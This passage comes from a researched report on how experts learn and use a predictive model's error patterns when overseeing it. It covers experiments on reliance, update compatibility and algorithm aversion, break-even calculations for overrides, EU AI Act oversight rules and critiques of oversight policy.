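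How well players learned also depended on how strictly Marvin's failures followed the rule. In the easiest version, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. When it failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, players found the rule harder to learn but still improved over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the others, the share of players who chose the best action stayed close to half. These players also had less to gain from learning the rule, because accepting Marvin's answer on an object that didn't fit it earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, instead of 4.

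The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so the results describe the more successful players. The hardest version was very difficult even for them, and real models probably resemble that version more than the easy ones. In the opening example, 100 typical cases would include 8 errors among the 20 weak cases and 2 among the other 80. Even in the weak cases, someone learning from experience would see the model succeed more often than fail. A forecast record can help because it contains many more cases than one person can remember.

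Two equally accurate models can therefore lead to different results when people use them. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its failures are easier to recognise. For example, if another model were right 92% of the time and its errors were spread evenly over all cases, the expert could not improve on 92% by choosing when to override it. With the less accurate model from the opening example, she could reach 94%.

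### When a more accurate update leads to worse decisions

Updating a model can make an expert's knowledge of it out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95% but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

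Suppose the old version of a model made 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, none of them on elderly patients. The doctor knew where to look and caught 40 of them, and she stopped checking the predictions for elderly patients. The new version makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, but all of them are on elderly patients, so she catches none. The number of wrong decisions doubles from 10 to 20, although the model makes 60% fewer mistakes.

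The researchers tested this effect in the assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on objects it had also failed on before, for example on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players earned more than players who had no update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and they earned less than they would have with the old version.

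Bansal and colleagues propose measuring an update's compatibility as

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

The researchers calculated compatibility for models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained the first version of each model on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Most real updates probably change a model less, since few models in use have learned from just 200 examples. The researchers could improve compatibility by penalizing mistakes more heavily in training when the first version had got the case right. The first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but reaching high compatibility reduced it more.

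Compatibility is itself an aggregate metric, and it can be high even when there is a serious problem. In the hospital example, the old version was right on 950 patients and the new one is right on 930 of these, so compatibility is 98%. Yet the doctor makes twice as many wrong decisions. A list of the 20 patients that only the old version got right would be more useful to her, because she would see that they are all elderly. A developer can produce this list by running both versions on the same past cases.

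### Telling people where a model fails

The players had to discover Marvin's failures for themselves. Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can read about an AI system's failures in behaviour descriptions. They recruited 225 workers on Mechanical Turk and gave each person one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw an AI system's answers, and 25 saw the answers with behaviour descriptions. The researchers later excluded 16 people, most of them for failing an attention check.

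Everyone labelled 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control how often it was wrong. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items from one weak subgroup and 1 of 5 from another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73% (22 of 30), although the researchers had told people it was 90%. On the ten items from the weak subgroups, the researchers showed the third group a message, for example that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of item or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

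| Task | Weak subgroups | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (95% interval: 6 to 22) |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (95% interval: 0 to 16) |

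In the bird task, people with descriptions did better than the AI alone or people alone. In the review task, they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. In the satellite image task, people were right about 90% of the time without help, so they had little to gain from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

The table compares people who had descriptions with people who had no AI. The more relevant comparison is with people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions, and the overall difference between those two groups was not significant in any task. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the descriptions help than its headline results suggest.

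The researchers identify two ways descriptions can improve decisions. One is by helping people correct the AI where it is weak, and the clearest evidence comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without AI, because they trusted wrong answers to a question they could have answered themselves. People who saw the descriptions did no worse than people without AI.

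Descriptions can also lead people to rely more on the AI where it is strong. The researchers saw this on the ordinary items and considered it the more consistent effect. They suggest that when people can attribute most errors to well-defined subgroups, the AI seems more reliable elsewhere. But the significant differences they report on ordinary items again come from comparisons with people who had no AI, so this effect needs further testing.

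On hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference in either weak subgroup. The researchers think people did not know what to do with the warning. Without AI, people were right on only 56% of the reviews, hardly better than guessing, so someone who rejected the AI's answer had little basis for choosing a better one.

They could also have used the warning as a signal to reverse the AI's answer. Each review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on 80%. A person who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared and accepted it otherwise would have been right on 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 reviews, or 87%, without judging any of them. The actual results were far lower.

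Reversing the model's answer works only when there are two possible answers and the model is wrong more than half the time. In most other cases, the person has to know the right answer or get it from somewhere else. The duty forecaster can correct for a known bias on clear January nights, but if she reads only that the model is "often inaccurate" then, she has to work out the temperature herself. She may still respond to the warning by asking a colleague or waiting for the next observation, but the workers in the experiment had no such options.

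People who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a developer who had asked only for these ratings would have missed the large difference on woodpeckers.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people needed practice. On reviews, the accuracy of those with descriptions rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or 18 points over the whole task, and on birds it rose half as fast. The task was easier than most real work in one respect, because the message appeared on exactly the items it applied to. A forecaster who reads a list of weaknesses has to notice later when one of them applies, unless her software does this for her.

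### Teaching with selected cases

A behaviour description requires a subgroup that someone has found and can put into words. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose teaching people with selected cases before they start working with an AI system. A computer chooses the cases as follows:

1. For each past case, it determines whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
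2. It assumes that a person who faces a new case will remember any similar teaching cases and do what was right for those. If no teaching case is similar enough, the person falls back on an earlier habit.
3. It selects the teaching case, and the range of similar cases to which the lesson applies, that would most reduce the errors that the person and the AI make together.
4. It adds this case to the lesson and repeats the search.

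Which cases to show therefore depends on the person's habits. In the opening example, someone who always follows the model needs to see a weak case first, because learning to override the model there would raise her accuracy from 90% to 94%. Someone who always ignores the model needs to see a strong case first, because learning to follow it there would raise her accuracy from 80% to 94%.

The researchers tested the method with Mechanical Turk workers who answered questions about passages of text. In the teaching phase, people answered each selected question, learned how they and the AI had done, and saw what similar questions had in common. They then wrote a lesson about when to trust the AI. About half correctly identified where the AI failed, and these people did better in the test that followed.

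The people who worked out the pattern may have been more able or more attentive to begin with, so their better performance is not necessarily due to the lesson. The other half did not learn the pattern even though the computer had chosen the cases to teach it, so experts who merely browse a gallery of failures may well miss it too.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest using cases to cover failures that descriptions have missed. The selection method also requires an estimate of how often the person herself is right on different kinds of case. A weather service that archives its forecasters' own corrections could provide this estimate, but many organisations keep no such record.

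A model's stated confidence can also show when to rely on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a theoretical paper that shares only its main title with the assembly-line study, distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, the ability to give right predictions higher confidence than wrong ones. If the model in the opening example stated 97.5% and 60% confidence for the two groups, the expert could identify the cases it handles poorly without knowing what they had in common. According to the paper, developers can often repair calibration after training, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

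### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Teaching people about a model's failures may lead them to abandon it altogether. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this reaction in five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants predicted how well business students had performed compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers.

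Some participants first made practice forecasts, some saw a statistical model's forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Those who made or saw forecasts also learned the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human forecasts were the participant's own in four experiments and another person's in the fifth.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' in every experiment. In the first, its forecasts of the students' rank were off by an average of 23 percentile points in the practice rounds, compared with 27 for the participants. In the larger airline experiment, the model was off by 4.4 ranks and the participants by 8.3.

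In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. When the researchers counted only people who had seen the model do better, the effect was still significant in three of the four experiments.

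In the first experiment, people who had seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 among people who had not. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model's average error of 23 percentile points was large and people may have expected better. But seeing their own larger errors hardly reduced participants' confidence in their own forecasts.

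We can learn only a limited amount about error information from these experiments because people had to choose either the model or the human for all the forecasts that counted. They could not follow the model in some cases and override it in others. They also saw individual errors with no explanation of when such errors were likely. Seeing an error could therefore make the model less attractive but could not help them use it better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where the errors were, let them decide case by case, and found no significant loss of trust.

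Because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated a smaller airline experiment, this time with 1,036 people, and confirmed the effect. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Weather forecasters usually have this freedom, so they may be less inclined to reject a model outright.

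People's beliefs about how a model learns may also affect whether they take its advice. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. The researchers propose emphasising that algorithms can learn. If a model stays the same between updates, this would encourage the mistaken belief, held by several of the American weather forecasters, that it is learning during that time.

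Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found little sign of aversion to AI. They asked 203 Mechanical Turk workers to answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how another person or an AI system had done on them. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more answers right than they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates mostly within the first four to six sets. Even after 16 sets, they rated accurate AI systems about 0.6 answers higher than similarly accurate people. However, participants only estimated performance and did not have to choose whom to rely on.

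*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how strongly people react to errors. In its experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | 50 cents × observed success rate |
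|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as Anthis and colleagues had expected. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows what the chance would have been worth if the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate. That value fell by 20 cents between the first and last rows, but bids fell by only 6 cents. By this measure, people did not overreact to the additional errors, though their bids were low throughout. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

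The researchers had also expected people to bid less if the tool failed on simple diagrams than if it failed on complicated ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people may accept a tool with odd weaknesses as long as the pattern is clear, which would fit the results of the assembly-line game. They have not yet tested this by varying how easy the pattern is to learn. Few studies have compared patterns of error directly, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper from July.

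### People who know the field

Almost all of these participants were students or online workers. Professionals know more about their cases, and a fault in a real system showed what they can do with that knowledge. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

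The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, while it was in use. The researchers recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or nearly the same, but some were clearly wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

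The workers had the caller's account and direct access to the records, but no behaviour descriptions and no warning about the fault. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* stresses the access to records in its summary of the study, since workers could look up the correct family history when the tool had it wrong. The study is therefore evidence for giving experts case information that does not come through the model. It does not test whether information about the model's past errors would have helped them further.

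In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct inputs, so the comparison does not show whether the workers were right about the danger to a child. If a family's records were correct but the model's estimate based on them was inaccurate, the workers may have been less able to notice the error.

Other professionals have corrected some kinds of mistake but not others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. They tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Expertise can also make people too confident in their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people with more expertise relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and performed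 worse as a result.

Experience with similar systems can also mislead people. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) studied people who had played the strategy game StarCraft 2 for 50 to 100 hours. The players could choose when to use an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. They already had firm ideas about how game AI behaves, many of them wrong. The researchers found no evidence that playing with the helper significantly improved these ideas. After studying explanations of the helper's actions, the players better understood when it would do well, and their results improved.

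Knowing how models work is also different from knowing the field. In *Evaluating Forecasting, Knowledge, and Visual Analytics*, Lu, Steptoe and colleagues (2021) recruited 40 machine-learning experts to forecast films' box-office takings using charts and a mediocre model. The model's R² was about 0.7, which left a knowledgeable person room to improve on it. The researchers gave participants different amounts of knowledge through training. But these participants understood models and had just learned about films, so they were in some ways the opposite of a duty forecaster, who has known the weather for years and may know little about machine learning.

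The results from online workers are therefore an uncertain guide to how much professionals would gain. When a warning makes an expert doubt the model, she is more likely to know the right answer herself, so the warning should help her more than it helped people judging hotel reviews. But she may notice the failures without a warning, as people did with the satellite images. She also works with a model for months or years, while Cabrera and colleagues gave people about 15 minutes. She therefore has more time to learn the model's weaknesses, but also more to unlearn after an update.

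The findings about which patterns are easy to learn probably carry over better, because experts also have limited memory and attention. Experts may even find learning harder than the players did, because many of them wait much longer for the right answer. None of these studies compared the decisions of working professionals who had descriptions of a model's weak subgroups with those of colleagues who had the same model but no descriptions. A weather service already records forecasts and outcomes, so it could run such a trial fairly cheaply by giving forecasters the descriptions on randomly chosen shifts. But they would remember the descriptions on later shifts, so the service might have to randomise by office instead.

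## What error information contributes to human oversight

A forecaster who knows that a model predicts temperatures that are too high on clear January nights can correct its forecasts herself. An organisation that depends on the model usually also wants someone to notice serious errors and prevent the harm they would cause. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. By that standard, an overseer who understands a model perfectly but cannot act on her knowledge is ineffective.

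### From knowing a weakness to preventing harm

Suppose that a wind model often predicts too little wind in easterly winter storms, and that it forecasts 25 knots from the east for tomorrow. For a harbour master's knowledge of the model to prevent an accident, five things have to happen:

1. He knows that the model has this weakness.
2. He notices that tomorrow's forecast is a case of it.
3. He has a better estimate of the wind, or a safer plan.
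4. He has the time and authority to close the harbour.
5. Closing the harbour prevents damage that would otherwise have occurred.

An expert can learn about a model's weakness from its forecast record. The record can also help him notice that the weakness applies to tomorrow's forecast, if his software compares each new forecast with past ones and displays a warning.

The record of past errors gives the expert a better estimate only if the model's estimates for similar storms were consistently too high or too low. Otherwise the expert needs another model, a new observation or their own knowledge of the harbour. Finding a better estimate gets harder as models improve. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in a 1983 paper on automation that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine.

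Information about a model's errors does not give experts the time or authority to act on it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A list of the algorithm's weaknesses would have addressed only the lack of training.

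Overseers must also want to find errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many sent the notices without a proper review because their performance targets rewarded the number of notices, not their accuracy.

Whether acting on a prediction changes the outcome depends on circumstances outside the model. Closing a port protects nobody if the ships have already left, and a hail warning does little for a farmer who cannot move his crops.

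The harbour master prevents harm only if all five steps succeed. If each step succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it, he would prevent harm in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of cases. Perfect error information that raised the first two steps to 100% would increase this to 0.8³, or 51%. That is a large improvement, but he would still fail to prevent harm in about half of the cases, for reasons unrelated to what he knows about the model.

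### When it pays to override a model

Oversight can also do harm, because overseers override good forecasts as well as bad ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 forecasts are seriously wrong. An expert who reviews them all catches 60% of the serious errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the good forecasts. (The figures in this example are invented.)

| | Overridden | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
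| Seriously wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Good | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All forecasts | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

She is six times as likely to override a bad forecast as a good one, but only 30 of her 125 overrides (24%) are justified, because good forecasts are 19 times as common as bad ones. Her overrides save money overall only if a caught error saves, on average, more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times what a wrong override costs. At a harbour where an unnecessary closure costs €10,000, a caught error would have to save more than about €32,000 on average.

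More generally, the break-even ratio is

S/C = (1 − p)f / (ph),

where p is the share of forecasts that are seriously wrong, h is the share of these that the expert catches, and f is the share of good forecasts that she overrides.

| | Errors caught | Good forecasts overridden | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 3.2 |
| She catches 80% of the errors | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 2.4 |
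| She overrides only 4% of the good forecasts | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 1.3 |
| The model makes only 10 serious errors | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 16.5 |

Error information can help the expert catch a larger share of the model's errors and wrongly override a smaller share of its correct predictions. In this example, reducing wrong overrides lowers the break-even ratio more than catching more errors does. But catching the ten additional errors in the second row is worth more than avoiding the 57 wrong overrides in the third if a caught error prevents more than 5.7 times as much harm as a wrong override causes.

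The last row is a reason not to treat oversight as a permanent safeguard. If the model improves and the expert's two rates stay the same, her overrides can start to do more harm than good, unless the few remaining errors are extremely serious.

The calculation assumes that she makes a better decision each time she catches an error. If her own forecast is no better than the model's in 10 of the 30 cases, only 20 useful corrections remain and the break-even ratio rises to 4.75. Detecting errors is also not enough for what Gaube and colleagues call "synergy", the most demanding kind of effective oversight. It requires people to correct wrong outputs and rely on right ones, so that at best they and the AI system together outperform either alone.

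### Choosing what to check

Oversight also takes up the expert's time, and people who oversee an AI system may spend it redoing the system's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 students and researchers in psychology and computer science, all of whom had graded student work before. In four groups of three, they checked an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. They had a sample solution, the answers, the AI's points and 20 minutes for all 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

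Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They found this inefficient and concluded that they could not check everything. Some felt frustrated or useless. One participant described falling back into old grading habits because of how the answers were formatted.

Looking back on the task, all four groups thought it better to check only some of the answers, but they had different ideas about which ones. Some wanted to use the AI's strengths and weaknesses to choose, checking unusual answers and those with zero or full points because they expected the AI to do worse on these. One group wanted to look for students who would fail because the AI had given them too few points. Participants also considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

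Regrading everything is a reasonable instinct. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its estimates, unless they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. But an overseer who regrades every answer saves no time, and she cannot do it well in 15 seconds per answer.

Participants had no record of the AI's past errors, so they had to guess at its weaknesses. They asked for this kind of information, including confidence scores and accuracy figures. One thought switching from grading to overseeing would have been easier if they had known more about the system. Faas and colleagues suggest showing the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, which might convey its general strengths and weaknesses better than a score for every answer. They ran the workshops to learn how people approach the task and what they need, so the results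 do not show which approach finds the most errors.

A forecast record can replace the guesses. Suppose it shows that 200 of the 1,000 forecasts in the earlier example belong to a subgroup where the model is weak, and that such subgroups usually contain 40 of the 50 serious errors. The expert still catches 60% of the errors she reviews and overrides 10% of the good forecasts.

| | Reviews all 1,000 | Reviews the 200 weak cases |
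|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 26 |
| Good forecasts overridden | 95 | 16 |
| Break-even ratio | 3.2 | 0.7 |

She reads a fifth of the forecasts and catches four fifths as many errors as she would by reading them all. Reviewing the other 800 would catch 6 more errors but add 79 wrong overrides. Even ignoring the time it takes, that would be worthwhile only if catching an error did more than 13 times as much good as a wrong override did harm. Helping to choose which forecasts to review may be the most useful thing error information can do for an overseer who has little time.

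The cases an overseer chooses to check also determine which mistakes she can correct. A grader who looks only at full marks can only take points away, which one participant in the workshops disliked doing. Another participant had a more positive experience trying to save students from failing because of an AI error, but this approach leaves undeserved passes in place. An overseer who checks only for known weaknesses will miss new ones, so she should add a small random sample of the remaining cases.

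### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. It distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Articles 13, 14 and 15 cover much of the information that an overseer needs.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. The provider must declare that level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the article sets no metric or minimum, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, urges providers to communicate the figures clearly and without misleading statements.

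Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, this includes:

- the accuracy that users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- when appropriate, the system's performance for specific persons or groups on which it is meant to be used
- when appropriate, relevant information about the training, validation and test data
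- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight.

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint the article's text in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*.

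These provisions address what overseers know and whether they have the means to intervene. Article 14 does not specify how much time they should have, and no law can ensure that they know a better answer than the system's. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

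The Act's phrase "persons or groups of persons" suits a model that assesses patients or job applicants, but it does not obviously cover subgroups such as storm days. The duty to state circumstances that affect accuracy is more relevant to a wind model, and on a plain reading it would include storms. But a provider who has never calculated the errors for storms separately may not know that storms affect the model's accuracy.

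### Declared accuracy and access to the record

With a model's forecast record, a deployer can judge its accuracy herself instead of relying on the provider's declaration. Wind model B, from the earlier harbour example, had a mean absolute error of 3.8 knots overall and 20 knots in storms. A provider could truthfully declare the 3.8 knots without mentioning the storm error. With the record, the harbour authority could calculate the storm error itself, compare the model with its old one on the same days, and examine the worst cases.

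Article 13 does not list the provider's individual test cases among the required contents of the instructions, but it does require, "where relevant", a description of the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the system's logs. A deployer can build a forecast record by adding outcomes to the logged predictions, but the record starts only when the deployer begins using the system, which is too late to inform the decision whether to adopt it. An organisation that wants to examine past forecasts before buying a model would probably have to negotiate access to them or run the model on trial.

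### Which prediction systems count as high-risk

*High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under EU legislation listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an independent assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. Or it may serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and justice.

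Many forecasts fall outside both categories. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting energy demand to optimise the grid |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support critical decisions, such as a shutdown | Forecasting grid imbalances for operational planning |
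| Linking water levels to lock management for road traffic | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |

The Commission bases the distinction on whether the system has a direct safety function. It accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the system and that harm. It also excludes a system that warns the control centre of impending outages, partly because the system does not act by itself and only gives the operator more options. A human decision maker can thus be one reason a system falls outside the rules on human oversight. The examples do not include an ordinary weather model, whose classification would presumably depend on its use.

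These examples come from the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the 2 February deadline, and the consultation ran until 23 June. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on how to comply is to follow.

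The obligations do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The start dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are now 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the obligations were postponed because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

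The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. Some experts may therefore work for years with a model whose provider never had to declare its accuracy under the Act.

The standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into requirements that a provider can check. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed on special measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted a standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management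 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A published standard gains its full legal effect only after the European Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers who follow the standard can then benefit from a presumption that they comply with the Act.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, as most research suggests, and that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security and make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency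 and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Green's claim about what people can do probably holds better in some fields than in others. He discusses government decisions about individuals, such as whether a judge should release a defendant before trial. Officials may learn late or never whether such a decision was right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out within days. Even in the settings he discusses, people catch some errors. Users of the Allegheny County child-welfare tool, which some of his documents cover, were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong.

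But his second argument can apply even when overseers are useful. The expert in the example caught 60% of the serious errors, and 20 still got through. If an agency adopted the model only because she was there to check it, those 20 errors are a result of the oversight policy. Researchers would have to study the agencies to learn how often they reason this way, because error statistics don't measure it.

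Error information could even make it easier for providers to shift the blame to users. A provider who has disclosed that a model is unreliable in storms can say that the harbour master was warned. The EDPS describes a similar problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in some cases recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

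Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would not abolish human judgement or ban algorithms. It has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. If the algorithm is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it even with an overseer. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

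A forecast record would be valuable evidence in the first stage, because it shows how often and where the model fails before anyone depends on the model. Measuring how well people can oversee the model requires a separate test with people.

### Asking more of oversight

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still considers oversight useful as one safeguard among several. It warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system, and says developers must make systems accurate and reliable from the outset. Following Sterz and others (2024), it names four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Error information contributes directly only to the second condition, relevant information.

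According to the EDPS, operators' knowledge of a system's limitations is also not enough, and the system should have safeguards that keep it from operating beyond its intended function. Past errors can help developers decide where to set these safeguards. If a wind model has been inaccurate whenever it predicted more than 40 knots, the software could withhold those forecasts and alert the harbour master instead of relying on him to remember the problem.

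The EDPS puts most of the responsibility on organisations, which it says should give overseers enough time and make sure nobody has to fear the consequences of overriding the system. Even then, overseers may put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Participants tended to do so in experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, and they were no more inclined to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not.

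Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers because a lone overseer is a weak safeguard. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, people look for problems across many cases, which leads to retraining or redesign. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual obligations.

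Error information is also useful for reviewing a model's record over time. A harbour master on duty sees one doubtful forecast at a time and may never notice that the model predicted too little wind in 9 of the last 12 easterly storms. An analyst who reviews the record every month can notice this and ask for a correction, which would help every harbour that uses the model. She has more time than the harbour master, but she too needs the authority to have the model changed.

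The framework came out of discussions at a 2025 research seminar and is a proposal for how to organise oversight. It only partly answers Green, because its layers monitor a system already in use, whereas he wants the public to decide beforehand whether an organisation should use the system at all. An agency could follow both proposals.

### Testing overseers instead of ticking boxes

Regulators will also have to decide how an organisation can prove that its oversight works. In one approach that Langer and colleagues describe, an auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had suitable training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers caught no errors. In *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025), Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci report a similar concern from interviews with eight legal, compliance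 and technical experts. Participants feared that vague rules on explaining AI systems would lead companies to adopt superficial solutions just to comply.

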